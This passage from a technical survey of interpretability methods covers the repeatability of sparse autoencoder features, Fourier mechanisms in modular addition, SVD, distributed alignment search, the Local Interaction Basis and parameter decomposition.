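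where the constant C doesn't depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. The theorem assumes that every input has exactly K active atoms, that their strengths vary over a full range, and that no atom always accompanies another.

The guarantee is weak. If the probability of the i-th most common atom is proportional to i^(−α), with α greater than 1, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows in proportion to m^(1−1/α), where m is the dictionary size. With α = 2, making the dictionary four times as large only doubles that number, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary halves. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

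The third theorem extends the result to hierarchical features, such as "dog" and "labrador". It guarantees latents that are active at the right times, though their directions may differ from the atoms'. Peng and colleagues avoid absorption, which merges "dog" with "labrador", by allowing up to K active directions without rewarding the use of fewer, and by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. In those cases, the merged dictionary would need a negative coefficient for "dog". AI produced the final proofs, and Peng and colleagues provide computer-checked versions in the Lean language.

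### Testing the theory on embedding models

The theory leads to three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small SAE have matches in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different data share latents for the features that are common in both datasets.
3. A sufficiently large SAE has latents for both general and specific features, even if smaller SAEs have lost the general ones.

Peng and colleagues tested these on Gemini Embedding 2, which has 3,072 dimensions, and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which has 4,096. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

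To test the first prediction, they compared an SAE of 4,096 latents with SAEs of the five larger sizes. The smallest SAE's directions had a match at every larger size 72.6% of the time in Gemini and 69.4% of the time in Nemotron. When they matched latents by activations instead of directions, the rates were 59.7% in Gemini and 66.4% in Nemotron.

For the second, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of data, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of selections, compared with a maximum of 15% and a median of 1% for PCA.

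For the third, they used word prefixes, places and biological species as known hierarchies. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents were best at recovering every level of these hierarchies. The table shows how often the Gemini latent closest to "starts with a" was active on inputs with each of four longer prefixes.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
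| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent breaks up at the middle size and returns in the largest SAE. The larger SAEs were also allowed up to 128 active latents per input, instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit for the small SAEs to match, the dip disappeared. This suggests that too tight a limit on active latents causes much of the splitting.

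These results are good evidence that SAEs find some of the same structure at different sizes and on different data. However, the 72.6% is about 2,970 directions, or 2% of the largest SAE, so the first test provides little evidence about rarer features. PCA is also a weak baseline, because a small change in the data can rotate axes with similar variances. And a direction could recur without being an atom if it marks some other pattern common enough for SAEs to learn.

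### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by read direction and once by write direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

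Two SAEs of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other SAEs. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to "the" and other common words in legal and formal text, and its description predicted its activations well. Its closest match in another SAE responded to punctuation.

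Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how repeatable each latent is by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counting how many of the other SAEs contained a match for it. They also compared several types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
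|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAEs were the most repeatable but reconstructed the activations worst. More training improves repeatability, but after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents still appeared in almost no other run.

Removing these unstable latents damaged the reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents were also active less than half as often on average, and their descriptions were more often about fragments of words.

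Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs choose different directions within the same subspace. They tested this on artificial 32-dimensional data with 100 features, eight of them active at a time. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent, so the spark was at most 3, below the 17 needed for unique codes. The SAEs found the other 80 features in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

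In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied a similar subspace from run to run, as this explanation predicts. But the effective dimension of that subspace was about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable latents. The unstable latents were thus far less concentrated than 20 features in a plane, so the mechanism may explain only some of the instability.

In a control experiment, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, yet automatic descriptions of their latents could still score highly. A high-scoring description is therefore not evidence that a latent would reappear if the SAE were trained again.

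Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They call on researchers to report the average cosine similarity between matched latents from separate runs, and they reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it seems to, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches, and Song and colleagues used smaller SAEs, a different part of the network, and the settings that gave the most consistent results.

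They also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, the opposite of what the other two studies found. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average similarity. Within the TopK SAEs, average similarity also rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

### Different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 small to test whether any size gives a complete set of features that cannot be broken down further.

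One test of completeness added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the 768-latent SAE. Adding these latents usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Adding the remaining latents mostly made the reconstruction worse, because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had, but they could replace the similar latents in it.

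One test of whether latents can be broken down was to train a second SAE on the 49,152 write directions of a first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It explained 55% of the variance in the write directions. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

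The parts resembled the latents of much smaller SAEs, so larger SAEs had combined directions that smaller ones kept separate. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, uses two of them to describe a blue square, while an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one.

### How much of the variation the theory explains

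Under the recovery principle, a larger dictionary should add rarer features, which fits the new latents that Leask and colleagues found in larger SAEs. The principle also fits the evidence that common latents are more repeatable. The atoms guaranteed to be recovered make up a smaller share of a larger dictionary, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained from different seeds overlap less as they grow.

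Composite latents such as "Einstein" are harder to explain. Peng and colleagues call them molecules, or directions that mix several atoms, and expect them to separate when the SAE has enough latents and allows enough of them to be active. Leask and colleagues' SAEs averaged 35 to 44 active latents per token, even though the largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest. The composites could therefore be due to too few active latents. Retraining those SAEs with more active latents per token would test this.

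A looser limit might still not separate colour from shape. If each colour and shape always has the same strength, the dictionary of nine combinations is exact whether one or two latents may be active. The dictionary of six is also exact when two may be active, so reconstruction error can't distinguish between them. The first theorem excludes this case by requiring strengths to vary.

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs become less repeatable across seeds as a looser limit lets more latents be active, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. The theory gives no guarantee for rare features, and it assumes that training comes close to the best possible dictionary. It therefore accounts for variation between sizes better than for variation between seeds. Peng and colleagues tested the theory only on embedding models, while the seed studies used the internal layers of language models, so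 the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

### SAEs designed to be repeatable

Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs can meet the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem. The codes are k-sparse by construction, and training reduces the reconstruction error. If the encoder recovers every k-sparse code from its decoded vector, the dictionary must satisfy the spark condition.

However, O'Neill and colleagues proved that an SAE's linear encoder can't do this for every k-sparse code when the dictionary is overcomplete and k is at least 2. Real SAEs also have nonzero reconstruction error. So the consistency that Song and colleagues measured does not follow from the theorem.

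Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require less. They prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct the data well and meet three conditions:

- **Restricted isometry.** It must hold only for the sets of latents that are active in some pair of inputs, not for every possible set.
- **Varied combinations.** No latent always accompanies another, and any latent can be the only one that two inputs share.
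- **Varied strengths.** The strengths of the active latents must vary in every direction.

When Nelson and colleagues checked their proof in Lean, they found that their original version of the third condition was too weak, and corrected it.

They also prove that a repeatable dictionary doesn't guarantee repeatable codes. If a dictionary has four directions in one plane, an encoder can get the same reconstruction from one pair or the other. Researchers therefore need to compare codes as well as directions.

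Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three stages. They allowed negative coefficients, added a penalty that encourages the restricted isometry property, and replaced the linear encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. The table compares pairs of SAEs trained with different seeds. "Code overlap" is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

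| Version | Artificial data: similarity of directions | Artificial data: code overlap | Pythia-160M: similarity of directions | Pythia-160M: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty too | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder too | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full version is almost perfectly repeatable on artificial data but the least repeatable on Pythia. Part of the improvement on artificial data is because Nelson and colleagues generated it from true codes with negative entries, which an ordinary TopK SAE can represent only by using two latents for one direction.

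On Pythia, the full version came nearly as close to restricted isometry as it did on artificial data, but its reconstruction error was 0.148 instead of 0.001. The theorem guarantees identical dictionaries only as the error approaches zero, so this is the condition that real activations fail most clearly. Nelson and colleagues attribute the error mainly to the difficulty of training, though the SAEs may also be too small to represent the activations well.

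Wang and colleagues try to make SAEs repeatable by putting their latents in a fixed order. Their ordered SAE is the limiting case of a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on are each trained to reconstruct the data as well as possible. They state a theorem that if the data are exactly sparse and the spark condition holds, the optimal ordered SAE recovers the true directions in order from most to least common.

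This can't be true in general. Suppose that the miniature layer's two features never occur together, that each is on in 10% of inputs, and that training gives equal weight to reconstructions from one latent and from two. If the latents have the true directions, the first one alone misses the second feature completely, and the average squared error is 0.05. If the first latent instead points halfway between the two features, it can approximate both, and the error falls to 0.029. The best ordered SAE therefore doesn't have the true directions.

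In artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs recovered the true directions better than ordinary SAEs, with an average similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.48. On Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs put latents in a more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs did, but their directions were less repeatable overall and more repeatable only among roughly the first thousand latents. The order matters little for interpretation, because researchers can match latents after training.

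### When the data are not sparse combinations

All these guarantees assume that a sparse dictionary generated the data. Dorrell drops this assumption and gives conditions that any dictionary minimising the sparse coding objective with an L1 penalty must meet. The conditions therefore apply to real activations too, but they describe the dictionary that minimises the objective, which need not be the one the network uses.

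His analysis shows which features this objective can keep separate. Features pass his test, whatever the angles between their directions, if the others still reach the extremes of their ranges whenever one of them is off. Mutually exclusive categories, such as kinds of animal, also pass whatever the angles if all of them are off in at least half of the inputs. Passing is necessary for a dictionary to be optimal, but not sufficient.

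Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE objective, since training can get stuck in different ones. Dorrell also shows that the starting point should stop mattering when there are at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points, because sparse coding then has an equivalent convex form, in which every local optimum is as good as the best. For a million activation vectors, that would take about 500 billion latents.

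A dictionary can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. In the "dog" and "labrador" example, every well-trained two-latent SAE with an L1 penalty will learn the merged direction, whatever its seed.

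## Bases built from a hypothesis about the computation

The "dog" and "labrador" directions and the merged pair fit the same activation vectors equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence, which could come from the rest of the network. A mechanistically derived basis takes its directions from a hypothesis about how the network computes, rather than from an assumption about how its activation vectors are distributed. The hypothesis may be a complete algorithm or a looser claim, such as that the important directions are the ones that affect the next layer most.

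Many of these bases have perpendicular axes, though not always in activation space.

### Fourier directions for modular addition

The clearest example is a small transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, much as 9 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, until it also got nearly all the other pairs right. From its weights and activations, they worked out that it adds a and b as follows:

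1. Turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. This places each number at an angle on a circle.
2. Combine these with trigonometric identities to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. For every possible answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
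4. Add up the results for several frequencies and pick the answer with the highest total.

With one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that scores well at one of them usually scores badly at others.

Step 3 needs two quantities per frequency, so the activations of the perceptron's 512 neurons should contain ten important directions. Nanda and colleagues looked for them in W_L, the matrix that turns neuron activations into a score for each answer, and found that

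W_L ≈ Σₖ (cₖuₖᵀ + sₖvₖᵀ)

Here cₖ and sₖ list the values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) for all 113 answers, and uₖ and vₖ are read directions in the space of neurons. The two sides differed by less than 0.55% of the size of W_L. The predicted waves explained 93 to 98% of the variance of the neuron activations along each of the ten read directions.

The best evidence comes from interventions. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the neuron activations along these ten directions, the network's loss halved. When they removed only that part, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability.

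The waves are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, and the lists cₖ and sₖ are perpendicular in the space of answers, but the directions uₖ and vₖ need not be perpendicular in the space of neurons. Directions for different frequencies should still overlap little, because 433 of the 512 neurons each respond mainly to one frequency and contribute almost only to that frequency's two terms.

Even this detailed algorithm determines only a plane for each frequency, not two axes within it. If we rotate uₖ and vₖ within their plane and rotate cₖ and sₖ to match, W_L stays the same. The axes depend on which answer we place at angle zero. ICA could not choose axes for features on a circle either, but that is not a failure here because no pair of axes is the correct one.

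This approach depends on having the right algorithm. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to find theirs, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Networks trained on the same task can also differ. According to earlier findings described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism, and one-layer perceptrons use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than one-layer transformers do. A theory of training could help researchers know what to look for. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers one for two-layer networks, in which Fourier features emerge from random starting weights through a "lottery ticket" mechanism.

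### Singular vectors of weight matrices

A less demanding hypothesis is that the directions a weight matrix stretches most are the ones the network uses. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix W as

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

To apply W to an activation vector, we take its component along each vᵢ, multiply by the singular value σᵢ, and add that amount of uᵢ to the output. The vᵢ are therefore read directions and the uᵢ are write directions. The vᵢ are perpendicular to each other in the input space, as are the uᵢ in the output space.

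SVD needs only the weights. If a singular vector lies in the residual stream, researchers can multiply it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token, then label the vector by reading the highest-scoring tokens. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Millidge and Black with noticing in 2022 that singular vectors of transformer weights are often interpretable.

Later work uses the same decomposition to study single components. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and perceptrons into singular directions and finds independent computations within one head or perceptron. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats each vᵢ as a detector and its uᵢ as the detector's effect. On GPT-2 models, this method identified the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an additional model, such as an SAE.

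However, a network's own read directions need not be perpendicular. Suppose that the miniature layer feeds a second layer, whose first neuron receives twice the first feature and whose second neuron receives the second feature. The weights are

| | neuron 1 | neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **next layer's neuron 1** | 2 | −2 |
| **next layer's neuron 2** | 0 | 1.414 |

The matrix's rows are the two features' read directions, at −45° and 90°, with the first doubled in length. The matrix separates the features perfectly, but its input singular vectors point at −52° and 38°, so each responds to both features. SVD describes how the matrix acts on vectors in every direction, regardless of which vectors the layer produces.

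In real networks, singular vectors reflect the data to some extent. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the singular values of pretrained transformers with those expected from random matrices. Both the largest and the smallest values departed from the random pattern, and the singular vectors for those values overlapped considerably with the PCA axes of the activations. Discarding directions with small singular values could therefore discard something the network has learned. The overlap doesn't show that singular vectors match features, because PCA axes, like singular vectors, have to be perpendicular.

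### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a proposed algorithm, written as a causal model that lists variables and specifies how each depends on the others. DAS then looks for the parts of the activation vector that play the role of those variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS with a network that outputs "true" when two inputs are both 1. It rotates the inputs by 20° to get two hidden values:

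- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The proposed causal model stores the two inputs as separate variables and then checks whether both are true. To test whether h₁ stores the first input, we run the network on (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1). The same swap in the causal model changes the output to true, but in the network h₁ + h₂ is 1.54, so the output stays false.

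If we instead undo the 20° rotation, swap the first rotated coordinate, and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the output changes to true, as the proposed algorithm predicts. The algorithm was right, but its variables did not correspond to individual neurons.

DAS uses gradient descent to find such a rotation in larger networks. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. Each variable has its own subspace, which can have more than one dimension, and these subspaces are perpendicular in activation space. In the original method, researchers had to try different subspace sizes by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the sizes, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

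Geiger and colleagues got perfect scores with DAS on two tasks. The first network received four items and had to decide whether the first two were equal to each other exactly when the last two were. DAS found subspaces for the two comparisons that could not be split into representations of the individual items. The second network, a language model, judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by one word, such as "mammal" instead of "dog". DAS found a subspace that behaved like the variable "the first word implies the second", but it could be split into one part for each word, so it stored the words rather than the relation between them. A perfect score is evidence that swapping a subspace has the predicted effect, but the network may not compute the variable until a later layer.

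Perpendicular subspaces can also prevent an exact swap when the features are oblique. Suppose we want to copy the miniature layer's first feature from a source input to a target input. If we swap the component along the feature's write direction, (1, 0), a source with only the second feature adds 0.707 of the first. If we swap the component along its read direction, (1, −1), the swap copies the first feature correctly but can change the second. The second changes by −0.707 when the source has only the first feature and the target has neither.

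Allowing transformations other than rotations solves this problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a form of DAS that can use any learnable, invertible function in place of the rotation. The transformed vector is divided into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that does not affect behaviour. In the miniature layer, multiplying by A⁻¹ would make every swap exact. The axes would be perpendicular in the transformed space but oblique in activation space, as in ICA.

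### The Local Interaction Basis

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, chooses directions by how strongly they affect the next layer. It does not require researchers to propose an algorithm first.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents the theory behind it. Many different sets of weights can make a network compute the same function, and this freedom hides the structure of the computation. Some of it comes from activation directions that never vary, or that vary without affecting the output. More comes from changing a layer's coordinates and adjusting the following weights to match. PCA axes generally change under such a transformation. The paper's proposed basis gives the same coefficients before and after, apart from changes of sign, unless some directions have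 equal effects.

LIB is a variant of this basis that considers effects on the next layer rather than on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. **Whiten.** Whiten the activation vectors, dropping any PCA directions with almost no variance.
2. **Measure effects.** For each input, calculate the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the next layer changes when each whitened coordinate changes slightly.
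3. **Rotate.** Average JᵀJ over all inputs to get a matrix M. Its eigenvectors are the new axes. They are also the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked on top of one another.
4. **Drop and rescale.** Remove directions with almost no effect, and multiply the remaining coefficients by the square roots of their eigenvalues, so that larger coefficients have larger effects.

The whole transformation is

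f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V D^(−1/2) U (x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average activation vector, U and D contain the PCA axes and variances, and V and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of M. The calculation runs backwards from the last layer, which uses ordinary PCA axes, because each Jacobian uses the next layer's new coordinates.

LIB and ICA have the same first step and differ in how they choose the rotation.

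| | ICA | LIB |
|---|---|---|
| First step | whitening | whitening |
| Choice of rotation | the least Gaussian coefficients | the largest effects on the next layer |
| No unique rotation if | two or more sources are Gaussian | two or more directions have equal effects |
| Axes are perpendicular in | whitened space | whitened space |
| Maximum number of directions | d | d |

In the miniature layer, the basis that LIB finds depends on the layers that follow. The table assumes that only one layer follows and that it is linear.

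| What the next layer computes | Angles of LIB's write directions |
|---|---|
| Twice the first feature, and the second feature, on separate neurons | 0° and 45° (the features) |
| Both features at equal strength, on separate neurons | not determined |
| The sum of the two features | 22.5° only |
| A copy of the activation vector | 22.5° and 112.5° (the PCA axes) |

In the first case, LIB recovers the features that SVD of the weights missed, because whitening accounts for the activations. In the third, it returns one direction for the number of active features. ICA would return the two separate features, but the next layer does not use the difference between them. In the last case, LIB reduces to PCA. In general, when all the layers are linear, LIB's coefficients are the PCA coefficients of the network's output.

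LIB's coefficients are uncorrelated, like ICA's, so LIB can't recover the exact directions of correlated features. For example, it couldn't return both "dog" and "labrador", even if the next layer used them separately.

For linear layers, each LIB direction affects only one direction in the next layer. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian changes with the input, so there may be no single rotation that suits every input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their rotation as a guess at the best one, and have not proved that it always gives the fewest interactions.

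### LIB on modular addition

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with PCA on five transformers trained on modular addition that differed only in their random seeds. They calculated how much each direction contributes to each direction in the next layer and drew the contributions as a graph.

LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that the network doesn't use. Across the five networks, a total of 14 PCA directions and 3 LIB directions in the layer between attention and the perceptron received input from the previous layer but had no visible effect on the next. These are rough counts made by eye. PCA had many more irrelevant directions in the last layer, but applying it after the next weight matrix instead of before would avoid most of them.

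If LIB also separated the parts of the algorithm, each of its directions should follow one Fourier frequency. The table shows how many of the ten most important directions in each layer have more than 90% of their variance explained by a single Fourier term.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PCA directions** | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| **LIB directions** | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |

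LIB has a clear advantage for only one seed. It made consistent progress on removing directions with no effect, but not on the different problem of separating the directions that remain.

The results for interactions were also mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the weakest interactions until accuracy fell to 99.9%. LIB needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer for all five seeds, but across the perceptron for only three. Measuring effects on the final output instead of the next layer made little difference. For one seed, 131 and 82 interactions remained across the two layers, compared with 133 and 82 for LIB.

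### An animal-or-vehicle direction

LIB did better on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. These networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified 47 to 48% of test images correctly. LIB needed fewer interactions than PCA between every pair of layers for all five seeds. With as few as 25 interactions between each pair of layers, accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

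In each layer, LIB also found one direction that accounted for most of the separation between animals and vehicles, while PCA spread this separation over several directions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen animal scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle. The direction in the final layer reached 0.932 by itself, almost as high as the whole network's 0.946.

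The true label, animal or vehicle, explained only 54% of the variance in this direction's coefficient. The rest could have been noise, or the direction could have had a second function. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by replacing each image's coefficient with the average for its true label. This should have lowered the network's accuracy if the direction had an important second function, but accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

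Some improvement was likely, because the replacement gives the network part of the correct answer. But the network could benefit only if later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles, so the improvement is good evidence for the label. It is weaker evidence for preferring LIB to PCA, because Bushnaq and colleagues report the correction only for the LIB direction.

### Language models

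On GPT-2 small, LIB's directions were no easier to interpret than PCA's. The first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. One marked the first position, another increased steadily with position, and two oscillated. PCA found much the same directions.

Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. For one direction, the strongest examples were mainly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, along with surnames beginning with H. Neither pattern explained the texts on which it was moderately active.

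Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions across GPT-2's attention and perceptron layers in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. They could remove slightly more with LIB, but the difference was noisy. LIB had a consistent advantage in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model for which they could use more data. They did not repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data, because an improvement similar to the one in TinyStories-1M would still have left too many interactions to interpret. They also found no evidence of separate modules in either language model.

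### Why LIB may have failed

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions. Like ICA, LIB returns at most d directions, so it would have to mix features that are in superposition. In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that a layer's activations and gradients are independent. They had already written there that dropping this strong assumption might require an overcomplete basis, which has more directions than dimensions.

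The experiments do not test this explanation, and the limit to d directions can't easily explain the whole result. ICA has the same limit, yet Liu and Han's annotators could label most of the ICA components they examined, including those from GPT-2 small. The comparison isn't fair, though, because Bushnaq and colleagues mostly read examples and did not test labels on new sentences.

The similarity to PCA suggests another possible cause. GPT-2's residual stream adds each layer's output to the existing vector, so each layer's activations are partly copied into the next. In the miniature layer, LIB returned the PCA axes when the next layer was an exact copy. If copying also dominates the Jacobians in GPT-2, it could make LIB's directions similar to PCA's there too.

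Bushnaq and colleagues hoped to extend LIB to overcomplete bases. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a later paper on attribution-based parameter decomposition, also draws on the idea that many weight changes leave a network's behaviour unchanged, but it looks for directions in weight space instead of activation space.

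## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

LIB used a network's weights to choose axes for its activations. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into simple parts, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues that a network stores everything it learns in its weights, so researchers should look for separate mechanisms there. For example, a network completing a line of code shouldn't need the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue, so we should be able to remove them for that input without changing the output.

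### Rank-one parts

Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, each the product of two vectors:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

As in SVD, each v_c is a read direction and each u_c is a write direction, but the directions within each set don't have to be perpendicular to each other. A part reads from one layer and writes to the next, whereas both directions of an SAE latent lie in the same space. A given layer therefore gets its write directions from the parts of the weights before it and its read directions from the parts of the weights after it.

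In the miniature layer, suppose again that the next layer's first neuron receives twice the first feature and its second neuron receives the second feature. Two parts add up to its weight matrix:

| Part | Read direction | Write direction |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Second feature | (0, 1.414) | (0, 1) |

When only the first feature is on, the second part reads 0 and we can remove it, so an input needs 0.20 parts on average. The two parts from SVD add up to the same matrix, but each responds to both features. The network therefore needs both parts whenever either feature is on, which averages 0.38 parts per input. Choosing parts so that each input needs few of them favours the features' read directions, which SVD does not find.

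A matrix can also be split into more parts than its rank. Elhage and colleagues' toy network uses a 2 × 5 matrix to represent five features in two dimensions. SVD splits this matrix into two parts because its rank is 2. But each column matters only when its own feature is on. So a decomposition that uses few parts on each input has five parts in total, one for each column, and their write directions form the pentagon.

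### From attributions to random removal

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains its parts to add up to the original weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output, keeps the k parts with the highest estimates, and trains these to reproduce the output without the others. It also penalises parts that have high rank or span many layers. In three toy networks whose mechanisms were known, APD recovered them with only small errors. It found one part for each feature in Elhage and colleagues' network, which was one of the three.

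*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD. First, each part is as large as the whole network, so splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would take 280 billion numbers. Second, researchers have to choose k in advance, and APD finds the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings. Third, gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

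Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses rank-one parts, each within a single matrix, so a part of a 768 × 768 matrix takes only 1,536 numbers. SPD also replaces k and the gradient estimates with a learned prediction of which parts an input needs, and tests the prediction by shrinking the other parts by random amounts. It succeeded on all of APD's toy networks and on two harder ones. However, SPD splits a mechanism that spans several matrices into several parts, which researchers must group afterwards.

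*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) introduced another method that looks for directions in weight space. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), this method reconstructs gradients instead of the weights.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports two problems with SPD on language models. SPD removes supposedly unnecessary parts at random, which could miss combinations whose removal harms the output. Removing the worst combinations could make the output worse than random. Some parts also seemed to combine two unrelated computations. The paper's new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), addresses both problems.

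### Causal importance and masks

VPD gives every part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means removing the part would change the network's output, and 0 means we can remove any amount of it without changing the output. Testing every combination of parts would take too long, so a second network learns to predict the importances from the first network's activations.

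During training, VPD multiplies each part by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 and the part stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The masked network should give nearly the same output as the original for every choice of r, so it must be possible to remove unimportant parts in any combination, fully or partly.

This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. In the miniature example, the next layer's first neuron has weights (2, −2). Suppose a decomposition splits these into part A, the weight of 2 on the first input, and part B, the weight of −2 on the second. When only the second feature is on, the activation vector is (0.707, 0.707) and the correct result is 0.

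| Part A | Part B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0 |
| removed | removed | 0 |
| kept | removed | 1.414 |
| removed | kept | −1.414 |

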